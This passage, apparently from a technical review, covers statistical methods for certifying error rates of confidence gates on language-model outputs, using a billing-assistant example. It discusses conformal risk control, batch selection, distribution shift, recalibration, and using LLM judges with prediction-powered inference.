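With a 15% target and 1,000 calibration cases, Lin and Dong report an average error rate of 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, with 46.2% of answers accepted. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the average error rate was 13.8%, with 58.7% of answers accepted. The error rate exceeded the target in 13% of individual splits on CoQA and 8% on MedMCQA. With only 100 calibration cases, these figures rose to 26% and 20%.

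These figures can't come from the rule as written. The rule adds a safety margin of about 0.85/n to the calibration average and requires the total to be at most zero at every threshold. At the strictest threshold, which accepts a single answer, the best possible average is −0.15/n, so the total is always positive and the rule never accepts anything. COIN's rule, taken literally, has the same problem. The comparisons are also puzzling. Without the requirement on stricter thresholds, the method is almost identical to LEC, yet Lin and Dong report that it exceeded the target in 65% of splits on CoQA, compared with about 26% for LEC. Their theorem may still be useful to someone who starts the list at a threshold that accepts a reasonable number of answers, but the experiments are weak evidence for it.

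For a 1% limit on the error rate among accepted outputs, the general finite-sample bounds on the average currently need tens of thousands of cases, while the high-probability guarantee needs hundreds. An average guarantee on accepted errors per query needs far fewer cases than one on the error rate among accepted outputs.

### Selecting from a batch

Another finite-sample average guarantee gets closer to the error rate among accepted outputs, but it applies to batches. Suppose the billing assistant drafts 1,000 answers overnight and the company decides in the morning which to send. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives a method that controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong answers among those selected from the batch. An empty selection counts as zero.

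Each new draft gets a *conformal p-value*. In the version best suited to gates, this is

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with a higher score) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few wrong answers in the calibration set scored as high as this draft. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, finds the largest k for which at least k of the m drafts have p-values of at most αk/m, and selects those drafts. With 999 calibration cases, a batch of 1,000 drafts and a target α of 1%, the company can send the 600 highest-scoring drafts if at most 5 wrong calibration answers score above the lowest-scoring of those drafts. Even if no wrong calibration answer scores that high, the company needs at least 166 calibration cases to select 60% of a batch at this target.

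The proof works for any sample size, with independent draws or a suitable form of exchangeability, and makes no assumption about how well the score ranks answers. The guarantee therefore holds even in the example where LEC failed, in which 2% of answers are wrong at every score and any nonempty selection has an expected error share of 2%. It holds there because the procedure selects nothing in at least half of all batches, and each empty batch counts as having an error share of zero. Customers who do receive answers still get a wrong one 2% of the time.

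The false discovery rate is the average share of errors per batch, and it gives every batch the same weight, however many answers the company sends. It can therefore differ from the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. Suppose that in 99 of 100 batches the company sends one answer, which is right, and in the remaining batch it sends 600 answers, all wrong. The average share of errors is 1%, but 600 of the 699 answers sent are wrong. Real batches are rarely so uneven, and the two measures nearly agree when batches are large and the acceptance rate is steady.

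For a batch of one, the share of wrong answers is 1 if the company sends a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The false discovery rate is then the number of accepted errors per query, and the procedure reduces to conformal risk control. The batch method therefore adds nothing new for an assistant that answers customers one at a time.

Jin and Candès also show that an average over all cases can be misleading about the selected ones. They looked for molecules active against HIV in a dataset where only 3% were active. A standard conformal method produced prediction sets that contained the true label for 90% of all molecules, as guaranteed. But about 80% of the molecules it predicted to be active were not. When the guaranteed coverage was raised to 99%, more than 35% of the selections were still wrong.

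Whether a limit on the share of errors is enough depends on how much harm a wrong selection does. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) recommends the false discovery rate for exploratory screening, such as choosing which drug candidates to test next. For highly risk-sensitive uses such as diagnosing disease, it suggests controlling the probability of making any false selection, which is much stricter for a large batch.

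## When no useful gate can meet the target

Any of these methods can end without certifying a gate. Sometimes more labels would fix that, but no amount of labeling will help if the model or its score isn't good enough to meet the target.

### The share a gate must withhold

If the model's error rate without a gate is above the target, simple counting shows how much any gate has to hold back. Write μ for the ungated error rate and p for the acceptance rate. Every wrong answer is either accepted or withheld. If the gate meets the target α, the accepted wrong answers make up at most αp of all answers. The withheld wrong answers make up at most 1 − p, because that is everything the gate withholds. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

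share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Suppose the billing assistant gets 10% of its drafts wrong and the target is 1%. Any valid gate must then withhold at least 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1%, of the drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong. A gate that withholds the minimum holds back 91 drafts and releases 909, of which 9 are wrong. All 91 withheld drafts must be wrong, so the gate's score has to rank them below all 900 right drafts.

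A stricter target barely changes the minimum. With a target of 0.1%, the minimum is 9.9%, and it can never exceed μ. This minimum will therefore rarely be the obstacle for a company that can withhold a third of its drafts.

The minimum can be much higher for graded losses, because withholding an output may remove only a small loss. Kotte replaces the 1 in the denominator with the largest loss that any output can have. In the earlier invoice example, a tenth of the invoices had one wrong field out of 20, so the average loss was 0.5% and the largest was 5%. For a target of 0.1%, the company would have to withhold at least 8.2% of the invoices, while the general formula gives 0.4%.

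### Ranking as the limit

If the score is unrelated to correctness, the accepted answers are a random sample of all answers, and 10% of them are wrong at every threshold. The gate can therefore meet the 1% target only by accepting nothing.

Real scores fall between this case and perfect ranking. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested a model on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The model answered 85.2% correctly. When the researchers withheld the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, 97.1% of the rest were correct, an error rate of 2.9%. With perfect ranking, withholding 14% would have been enough for a 1% error rate. The researchers withheld about 88% of the wrong answers, but reaching a 1% error rate while still accepting 60% of all answers would have required withholding 96% of the wrong ones.

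A clearly useful confidence score can still leave too many errors among the most confident answers. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates an agent's confidence and reports results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The least confident fifth of the answers contained half of the errors, but the most confident tenth was only 98% accurate. A gate that accepted just that tenth would have twice the error rate the billing company wants.

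The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, can hide this problem. It is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and 500 of those share the highest score with 20 wrong ones. The other 400 right answers come next, and the remaining 80 wrong answers come last. The AUROC is a respectable 0.86, but any gate that accepts anything must accept the 20 wrong answers at the top, so its error rate is at least 20/920, or 2.2%.

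Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this pattern in semantic entropy, a score based on how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. When Qwen3-4B answered general-knowledge questions, many answers had zero entropy because the repeated answers all agreed. Some of these were wrong, even though the AUROC was 0.84. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy-based score got the error rate below 15% at a useful acceptance rate. Adding a classifier trained on the model's internal state helped because it could distinguish between answers with the same entropy. These were small models, and the targets ranged from 5% to 30%.

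Some errors can't be predicted. If a customer has two contracts and doesn't say which one they mean, the draft may be right or wrong by luck, and no score computed from the question and the draft can distinguish the two cases. If every draft had at least a 2% chance of being wrong for reasons like this, no threshold could bring the error rate below 2%.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A certification can fail because the model is wrong too often, the score ranks errors badly, or there are too few labels. The company can check for each cause with labeled cases that it keeps out of the final test.

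To find out whether the model is wrong too often, the company labels a random sample of *all* drafts, including those the gate would withhold, and computes an exact lower bound on μ. If 30 of 300 drafts are wrong, the 95% lower bound is about 7.3%, so any gate that meets the 1% target must withhold more than 6% of the drafts. If the staff can handle only 5%, a better score would not be enough, and the company needs a better model or a looser target.

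To check the ranking, the company looks at the strictest threshold it could tolerate, say one that accepts 300 of 1,000 drafts. Suppose 9 of those 300 are wrong. The exact 95% lower bound on the error rate is then about 1.6%, which is already above the target, so more labels at this threshold would almost certainly be wasted. The problem is the ranking rather than the model, since about 900 of the 1,000 drafts are right, more than enough to fill the 300 places. The company needs a score that ranks the drafts differently. Rabanser and Papernot found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) that rescaling the old score rarely does this. They recommend scores that use richer information about each case or combine several models.

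If the lower bound on the error rate is below the target and the upper bound is above it, the gate probably failed because there were too few labels. With three errors in 600 accepted answers, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14% to 1.29%. The gate may meet the target, and a larger test could show that it does. With fewer than 299 accepted answers, the gate can't pass even if the labels show no errors.

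### Kotte's 716 configurations

Kotte ran the largest test of how often certification succeeds. It covered six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and up to six scores, which gave 179 usable combinations. Kotte tried each combination at target error rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% with 90% confidence, which made 716 configurations. The table shows how many each bound certified.

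| Task | Configurations | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in structured records | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Extracting names | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Answering questions | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

Nearly all the successes come from structured records, the one task that the models had almost mastered. Their average loss there was 3.3%, compared with 33% to 80% on the other seven datasets. At the 5% and 10% targets, no bound certified a gate on any other dataset. In the main split of the data, none of the certified gates exceeded its target on the test cases.

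Kotte concludes that the ratio of μ to α, not the bound or the score, determines the difficulty. This fits the results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The models got 80% of these wrong on average, so a gate with a 10% target would have to withhold at least 78% of the answers. It doesn't fit the results for the 72-billion-parameter model on humanities questions. That model was wrong 17% of the time, so a gate with perfect ranking could have met the 10% target by withholding 7.8% of the answers, yet no bound certified a gate. The only scores available for this model had an average AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54 on these questions across the models, barely better than chance. Combining several scores raised the average AUROC by only 0.004 and led to no certifications beyond those achieved with a single score.

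Some of the other failures occurred because there were too few labels. At the 5% target, Hoeffding's bound certified none of the 22 combinations for structured records. It needs 600 cases even with no errors, and the calibration set had at most 360. On the same data, the betting bound certified 12. A combination of Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities, which Kotte also tried, certified 94 of the 716 configurations.

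The order of testing probably also led to fewer certificates. Kotte's search tests thresholds in a fixed sequence, starting with the strictest one that accepts at least 20 outputs, which is often too strict. Even if every accepted output is correct, that first threshold must accept at least 150 outputs to pass at the 10% target under Hoeffding's bound, 71 under empirical Bernstein or 49 under betting.

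The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model could be certified, and even weaker evidence for a 1% target. With 360 calibration cases, none of the three bounds in the table could have certified 1% even if every record had been perfect. The records also came from templates, so there may have been fewer than 360 independent cases.

### Guaranteeing that the gate accepts something

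A guarantee on errors alone doesn't require a gate to be useful. The billing company could set its threshold so high that the gate releases only 10 of every 1,000 drafts. If those are almost always right, the gate meets the 1% target, but staff must still answer the other 990 customers. In an earlier run of Kotte's study, one gate for a small model made no errors on the test questions but withheld 98% of the answers.

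Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, propose a certificate that also covers the acceptance rate and the gate's *utility*, meaning the average value of the accepted outputs minus the cost of the withheld ones. The user first sets a target error rate, a minimum acceptance rate and a list of candidate gates, without looking at the certification data. For each candidate, the procedure then computes three bounds:

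1. An upper bound on the average of accepted × (loss − α), using the empirical Bernstein inequality. If this is zero or less, the error rate among accepted outputs is at most α.
2. An exact lower bound on the acceptance rate, which must be at or above the minimum.
3. A lower bound on the utility.

The procedure returns the candidate with the highest lower bound on utility among those that pass the first two tests. If no candidate passes both, it reports that the target is infeasible. Each bound accounts for the number of candidates, so with probability at least 1−δ, all three statements hold for the chosen gate.

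Suppose each answer the billing assistant sends is worth $4 to the company, and each one it passes to staff costs $5. A gate that accepts 60% of drafts has a utility of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5, or 40 cents per query. A gate that accepts 5% loses $4.55 per query. With fixed values, the utility depends only on the acceptance rate, so the third bound adds no information. It becomes useful when some answers are worth more than others.

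On ImageNet, Yu and Liu used 33,000 labeled images, a 5% target and a minimum acceptance rate of 1%. The highest acceptance rates they could certify for three image classifiers were 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9%. A textbook version of Hoeffding's bound certified nothing. It is a weak baseline because it divides its margin by the minimum acceptance rate, which puts the bound above 100%. A better version, which divides by a lower bound computed from the data, reached the same three maximums. Yu and Liu's method still certified more of the 35 candidates (21 against 7 for the weakest classifier), and the additional ones mainly had low acceptance rates. The classifiers could list several labels for an image, and a long enough list is almost never wrong, so a high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee useful answers here.

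The gain was clearer on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where the loss was the share of pixels the model mislabeled. With 4,000 images and a 10% target, the method certified a median acceptance rate of 22.1%, while Hoeffding's bound certified nothing. This loss varies little from image to image, which helps a bound that accounts for variance.

At a 20% target on ADE20K, another collection of labeled scenes, Hoeffding's bound did better by 4.3 percentage points for one model and 10.7 for another. Yu and Liu counted each image there as either right or wrong, so the loss varied much more. They also had only 1,500 images, fewer than the roughly 2,700 their theorem requires at those settings.

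On ImageNet, covering three quantities at once made the margins on the error rate 1.5 to 1.6 times as wide as those of a Bernstein bound that covered the error rate alone.

The billing gate would need even more queries. With a single candidate, a 1% target, 95% confidence and 60% acceptance, the procedure needs about 2,950 queries, with no errors among the roughly 1,770 that the gate accepts. A company with right-or-wrong labels and one fixed gate can use far fewer labels by splitting the 5% risk between two exact bounds, one on the error rate among accepted answers and one on the acceptance rate. At 97.5% confidence, 368 accepted answers without an error certify the 1% target. Bounding the acceptance rate requires no labels, since the company only has to count the drafts the gate accepts. If it accepts 600 of 1,000 randomly drawn drafts, the exact 97.5% lower bound on the acceptance rate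 is about 57%.

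## Which cases the guarantee covers

A certified error rate is an average over the population from which the company drew its calibration set, so the rate for some customers can be much higher. Suppose 90% of the answers that the billing gate accepts concern invoices, and 0.2% of those are wrong. The other 10% concern refunds, and 8.2% of those, or about one in twelve, are wrong. The gate still meets its target, because the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2%, or 1.0%.

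The average also depends on the mix of questions. If refunds grow to 20% of accepted answers after a price change, the error rate rises to 1.8%, even though the assistant is as good at each kind of question as before.

### Separate certificates for groups

The company can protect its refund customers by certifying each group of questions separately. With 20 groups, the Bonferroni correction gives each test a twentieth of the 5% risk, or 0.25%. For a 1% target, the zero-failure test then needs 597 accepted answers in each group, all correct (ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99, rounded up). That makes 11,940 labels in total, compared with 299 for one overall certificate.

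If a group makes up only 1% of accepted answers, the assistant has to produce about 60,000 accepted answers to supply 597 from that group. A group with a true error rate of 0.2% has only a 30% chance of producing 597 answers without an error, so the company would need a plan with a larger sample that allows a few errors.

A stricter overall certificate can also cover the groups. A group that makes up a tenth of accepted answers can have an error rate at most ten times the overall rate, so an overall rate of 0.1% ensures a rate of at most 1% in every group with at least a 10% share, including groups that nobody thought to define. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use the same arithmetic for prediction intervals in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*.

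To keep errors at or below 1% in each of 20 equal-sized groups by limiting only the overall rate, that rate must be at most 0.05%. Showing this takes 5,990 answers without an error, half as many as testing the 20 groups separately, but the method only works for an extremely accurate gate. A gate with 0.2% errors in every group meets the 1% target but has almost no chance of passing. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction intervals, no method that protects every possible group of a given size can do much better than limiting the overall rate in this way.

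*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested error guarantees for individual groups on three small models answering multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold for all groups, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. The paper's method computes an exact bound for each group and splits the error allowance among the groups. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, it had no violations in 500 trials for two of the models, but its acceptance rate was 22 to 37 percentage points lower.

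Their method still doesn't guarantee an error rate for each group. If an answer fails its own group's threshold, the gate can release it under a broader group's threshold. For those answers, the proof limits only the average error rate across the broader group.

### No guarantee for a single question

A customer would like to know the chance that a particular answer is wrong. This is hard to estimate because most questions are worded in new ways, so the experts see each one only once and learn only whether the answer was right.

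However many labels it collects, the company can't tell whether its assistant has a 1% chance of being wrong on every question or is always wrong on 1% of questions, scattered without any pattern, and always right on the rest. Labeled samples look exactly alike in both cases. But the error probability for a given question is 1% in the first case and either 0% or 100% in the second.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, turned this idea into a theorem. Take any method that gives an interval for each question's error probability and is right 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of questions and errors. If every question really has a 1% chance of a wrong answer, Barber's formula implies that the intervals are at least 10 percentage points long on average. This is true with 300 labels and with 300 million. (The theorem assumes that no exact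 question keeps recurring.)

To do better, the company has to make an assumption, such as that similar questions have similar error rates. This is often reasonable, but changing one word in a question can change the right answer, as when a customer asks about a refund after the deadline instead of before it.

### When the population changes

The company may certify its gate on English questions and then open in another country. Brom and Weigang tested such a case using MASSIVE, which contains the same requests in 52 locales (languages or regional versions of them). They set a threshold for Jev on English requests, with a 95% accuracy target, and applied it in the other 51 locales. The guarantee held in 8 of them. In the other 43, the gate missed the target in 31% to 100% of calibration draws, and Learn then Test did no better than an uncorrected threshold.

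The English gate accepted more than 99% of requests and was right on 96.2% of them, 1.2 percentage points above the guaranteed level. The guarantee held in every locale where Jev's accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less and failed in every locale where it fell by 1.2 or more. Jev's scores stayed well calibrated throughout, with an average gap between score and accuracy of at most 0.03, so a company that monitored only calibration would have missed the problem.

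Setting a new threshold in each language helped. With 1,000 labeled requests per locale, Learn then Test met the target in 35 of 51 locales for Laya as its developer released it, but the median gate accepted only 45 requests in 1,000. Brom and Weigang checked each locale on one fixed set of 1,000 requests, so chance differences between that set and the labeled requests probably explain some of the failures.

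Typing errors had a similar effect. Typos in 10% of the words lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of Laya on Portuguese requests from 97.3% to 94.4%. For this model, thresholds set on clean text failed in 11 of 12 noisy conditions, and in each of those 11 they failed in at least 95% of draws. Jev lost only 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy on average, but its thresholds still failed in 9 of the 12 conditions. The company should therefore calibrate on messages exactly as customers type them.

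Even new requests from the same collection can differ enough to break the guarantee. Brom and Weigang tested about 3,000 previously unsampled requests per language, and Learn then Test failed to meet the guarantee in two of six cases. In one of these, the model's accuracy was 96.5% instead of 97.5%, and the gate missed a 99% target in 30% of draws.

In their June 2026 audit of signal detectors, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang tested whether failures came from the shift or from the bounds themselves. They simulated six groups of cases with different error rates and used a confidence level of 90%. When they randomly split cases from all six groups between calibration and testing, the error rate exceeded the target in at most 1% of trials with the exact and betting bounds. When they calibrated the same bounds on three groups and tested on the other three,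 it exceeded the target in 9% to 30% of trials.

In their tests of a detector of AI-generated images, such failures came from leaving the hardest image generators out of the calibration set. With a 20% target, the exact bound never failed when at most one of the three hardest generators was missing. It failed in 21% of runs when two were missing and in every run when all three were.

Zhou and Wang also tried computing a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. In the simulation with a 10% target, this cut the exact bound's failure rate from 27% to 1%, but the acceptance rate fell from 62% to 2%, partly because each group had few labeled cases. The method also gives no guarantee for a new group that is harder than all the calibration groups.

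Kotte tested a more drastic change by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, such as from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. With a 10% target, the gates missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The models' average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so any valid gate would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs. The experiment shows how badly an old threshold can fail, but it is weak evidence about milder changes.

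### Reweighting old cases

The easiest shift to handle is *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more common but the probability of a wrong answer to any given input stays the same. The company can then reuse its old labels by weighting each case. If refunds go from 10% to 20% of accepted answers, each labeled refund counts double and each labeled invoice counts as 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. In the opening example, the weighted error rate is 1.8%, so the company can tell without any new labels that its threshold is too lenient.

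Weighted errors no longer follow a binomial distribution, so the exact bound doesn't apply. The bounds that do apply are looser because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the average. In the bound of Aldirawi and colleagues, the margin grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. A largest weight of 10 makes the margin ten times as wide, and narrowing it to its original width takes about 100 times as many labels.

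Usually the company also has to estimate the weights. The large-sample analysis in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) relies on the estimates converging as the number of cases grows, so a company can't use it to work out how large a margin it needs with 1,000 cases. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked for finite-sample guarantees on gates with both an error limit and a minimum acceptance rate. They proved that if the company knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can certify these gates reliably across all possible shifts, however many cases the company has.

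Their practical version assumes that the company can divide the population into a fixed list of cells in advance, and that only the cells' shares change. In 1,024 simulated settings, a procedure with known weights certified gates in 583, and the version with estimated weights did so in 8. Neither broke its limits. A plug-in rule with no guarantee clearly broke its limits in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their procedure did not certify any gate.

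Reweighting can't help if the right answers themselves change. If a new tariff makes last month's correct answer wrong, the old labels are out of date.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about how the population changes, but it does need continual feedback. Applied to a gate, it adjusts the threshold after every query:

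new threshold = old threshold + γ × (accepted error − α).

Here "accepted error" is 1 if the gate has just released a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, each released error raises the threshold by 0.0099, and every other query lowers it by 0.0001.

Adding up the steps over T queries gives

accepted errors per query = α + (last threshold − first threshold) / (γT).

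If scores never exceed 1, a gate with a threshold above 1 releases nothing and makes no errors, so the threshold can't rise above 1.01. If the threshold starts at 0.9, the observed number of accepted errors per query after T queries is therefore at most 1% + 11/T for any sequence of queries. This limit is 2.1% after 1,000 queries and 1.11% after 10,000.

That is a strong result for so few assumptions, but it limits only the long-run average of errors over all queries, not over accepted answers. The gate could release 11 wrong answers in a row at the start. After a long run without errors, its threshold will be lower, and it could release even more wrong answers in a row. The company also has to find out quickly whether each released answer was right.

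In Kotte's transfers between datasets, adaptive thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases at all seven step sizes, as often as fixed thresholds did. When the change was more gradual, they cut failures from 15 of 25 configurations to 1. Both results are hard to interpret because the update rule Kotte prints has the opposite sign, which makes the gate more lenient after an error.

### The limits of feedback on accepted answers

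Many companies get feedback only on the answers they release, for example through complaints. They can use it to detect that a threshold has become too lenient, but not to tell whether they could safely relax a strict one, because nobody checks the answers below the threshold.

Khosravi and Huo's *Conformal Selective Acting* is a method for gating a model that keeps learning while in use, such as a hospital assistant that is updated weekly. It runs an automatic checker on withheld outputs as well as released ones. If it checked only released outputs, its guarantee would still hold, but the gate could never become more lenient, so a gate that started by releasing nothing would never release anything.

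The billing company has the opposite problem. Its staff answer the withheld questions anyway, so marking the assistant's drafts as they go takes little extra work. But the withheld drafts are mostly the hard ones, so labeling them gives little information about the error rate among accepted answers. To estimate that rate, the company needs to audit a random sample of the answers it releases. Brom and Weigang used this arrangement in an experiment on changing data, with labels for every withheld item and a random 5% of the accepted ones.

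Kotte proves that feedback on released outputs alone can never guarantee an error rate under arbitrary change. An adversary can make the first released output wrong, which makes the observed error rate 100%. The argument is correct, but it applies equally when the company has labels for every earlier output, since the company never sees an output's label before deciding whether to release it. The guarantee fails because the population can change without limit from one query to the next. Kotte's own monitor, which gets labels for all outputs, had no violations in the 16 transfers because it withheld everything.

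### Monitoring and certifying again

Khosravi and Huo's method runs a separate betting test for each of 15 thresholds and uses the most lenient threshold whose test has passed. With high probability, the error rate among released outputs stays below the target α plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of released outputs. Even ignoring the constants in the formula, the margin is one percentage point after 10,000 released outputs, which is as large as a 1% target.

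The model may change between outputs, as long as the company fixes the model and the score before seeing the next label. The theorem also assumes that error rates rise as the threshold becomes more lenient, and that a safe threshold stays safe, apart from limited drift. The last assumption matters because a betting test keeps the evidence it has already accumulated, so a threshold certified in spring would still be certified in autumn even if its error rate had tripled.

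A second version of the method therefore cancels every certificate at scheduled times and restarts the tests. Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart requires roughly 100 to 400 outputs, but their target error rates were 5% or higher. With a 1% target, even a single betting test needs about 300 outputs without an error, and the gate releases nothing until some threshold passes its test.

In 480 runs on eight benchmarks, with targets from 5% to 30%, the observed error rate never exceeded the target. Khosravi and Huo also tried 16 settings with data arranged to be as misleading as possible. The method had no violations there either, but it released nothing in 9 of them. The abstract of *Conformal Selective Acting* is therefore wrong to say that the method avoided both violations and refusals in every setting.

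A company can also certify again in each period. Brom and Weigang compared this with other strategies on streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through. In some streams new topics appeared, and in others pairs of categories swapped meanings. The table shows how many of the 500-request windows after the change fell below the 95% accuracy target.

| Strategy | New topics | Swapped meanings |
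|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model and threshold | 94% | 96% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 94% | 95% |
| Retrain the model every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Repeat Learn then Test in every window | 37% | 21% |

Repeating the test worked best, but it used 302 labels per 1,000 requests in the streams with new topics and 572 in those with swapped meanings. It still missed the target in many windows, probably because a threshold based on earlier labels lags behind the change.

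Longer periods need fewer labels but can hide stretches of low accuracy. Brom and Weigang also gated forecasts of whether each of 1,428 monthly data series would rise or fall next. They applied Learn then Test to 12 time points together, with a 70% accuracy target, and the gated forecasts' accuracy fell below the target at a third of the 24 later time points.

A random sample of the answers released in November is enough to certify that month's error rate, but applying the result to December requires an assumption about change between the two months.

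The chance of issuing at least one false certificate also grows with repeated tests. If the company certifies every month and wants at most a 5% chance of any false certificate in a year, it can allow each test a 0.42% chance, and each test then needs 546 answers without an error.

### New models, prompts and tools

A certificate covers a complete system, including the model, the prompt, the tools, the scoring method and the threshold. If the company changes any of these, it must certify the system again, even if customers keep asking the same questions. Khosravi and Huo make this point about model updates, which change both the scores and the probability that an output with a given score is wrong. A new model can be more accurate overall and still make more errors among accepted answers if it gives its remaining mistakes higher scores. If a billing tool starts returning amounts in cents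 instead of dollars, most answers could be wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

Salem and colleagues had to recalibrate their gates after changing the prompt, but not after storing the models' numbers at lower precision to save memory. The company can't tell in advance which changes will require recalibration, so it has to test each one.

The company may not know that the system has changed, because a provider can update a model without renaming it. Rerunning a fixed set of questions every day will reveal many such updates, although identical answers don't prove that the system is the same. When the company makes a change itself, it can keep the old system running while it tests the new one. It can run the new system on the old calibration questions and label only the answers that differ, as long as those questions still resemble current traffic and nobody used them to develop the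 new system.

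## Using model predictions and selective labeling to save human labels

Expert time is most of the cost of certifying a gate. The billing company could have a language model, called a *judge*, check every accepted answer for far less money. The judge's verdict is a *judge label*. A *gold label* is one the company treats as true, usually because an expert checked the answer carefully.

The company can't treat judge labels as gold labels. Suppose 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. It then flags 0.80% + 0.99%, or 1.79%, of all accepted answers, nearly twice the true error rate. A judge that never flagged anything would give an estimate of zero. Collecting more judge labels makes the estimate more stable but doesn't correct its bias.

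### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a few gold labels to correct many judge labels. The judge labels N accepted answers. Experts label a separate random sample of n answers, and the judge labels those too. The estimate is

error rate ≈ (judge's flag rate on the N answers) + (gold error rate − judge's flag rate on the n answers).

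The second term estimates how far off the judge is on average. Because of it, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge may be. Its variance is

Var(judge label) / N + Var(gold label − judge label) / n.

Judge labels are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree.

In the billing example, 0.2% of all accepted answers are wrong but the judge doesn't flag them, and 0.99% are right but it does, so the judge disagrees with the experts on 1.19%. The difference between the judge's label and the gold label has a variance of 0.0119 − 0.0079², or 0.01184, while the gold label alone has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. The company would therefore need about 20% more gold labels with this method than if it ignored the judge. When errors are rare, the method helps only if the judge is wrong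 about the answers less often than the assistant is.

Suppose the experts find 8 errors in 1,000 answers, and the judge flags 13 of the same 1,000. The judge's flag rate on a very large sample is 1.79%, so these answers contain about 5 fewer flags than expected. They probably contain fewer errors than expected too, so the estimated error rate should be higher than the 0.8% the experts found. Prediction-powered inference adds the whole difference in flag rates, 0.49 percentage points, to get 1.29%. But more than half of the judge's flags are false, so the 5 missing flags probably correspond to fewer than 5 missing errors.

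Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add only part of the difference:

error rate ≈ gold error rate + λ × (flag rate on the N answers − flag rate on the n answers).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best λ is Cov(gold, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]. When N is large, this is the error rate among flagged answers minus the error rate among unflagged ones, here 44.7% − 0.2%, or about 0.445. Using this value raises the estimate from 0.8% to 1.02%.

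With the best λ and a large N, the method needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the usual gold labels, where ρ is the correlation between gold and judge labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a planning rule and show how to compute ρ from the error rate and the judge's two rates. In the billing example, the covariance is 0.008 − 0.01 × 0.0179, or 0.00782, and the variance of the judge labels is 0.0179 × 0.9821, or 0.01758. So

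ρ² = 0.00782² / (0.0099 × 0.01758) = 0.35,

and the company saves about 35% of its gold labels. With only 10,000 judge labels to go with 1,000 gold ones, the variance falls by 32% instead.

The result depends heavily on how often the judge wrongly flags right answers, because there are 99 right answers for every wrong one. The table shows how many gold labels give the same precision with a judge as 100 gold labels give without one. In every case, the judge flags 80% of the wrong answers.

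| Right answers flagged | Original method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 29 |
| 0.5% | 70 | 51 |
| 1% | 120 | 65 |
| 2% | 217 | 78 |
| 5% | 497 | 90 |

The same judge saves fewer labels when the gate is better. If 0.1% of the accepted answers are wrong, a judge that flags 1% of the correct ones saves only 6% of the labels, because more than 90% of the answers it flags are correct.

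The company also has to estimate λ, usually from the same gold labels. A sample of 300 answers contains only about three errors, which is very little data for that estimate. Angelopoulos and his coauthors describe tuning as essentially never worse than ignoring the predictions, but their theory is for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the small-sample variance for normally distributed labels. Tuning helped only above a minimum sample size, which depends on the correlation, and when the correlation was zero, tuning always made the estimate somewhat worse.

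### Labeling flagged answers more often

So far the experts have labeled a random sample, and the judge flagged fewer than 2% of the answers in it. The company already knows which answers the judge flagged, so it can send more flagged answers to the experts.

It can estimate the error rate separately for flagged and unflagged answers and then combine the two:

error rate = 1.79% × (error rate among flagged) + 98.21% × (error rate among unflagged).

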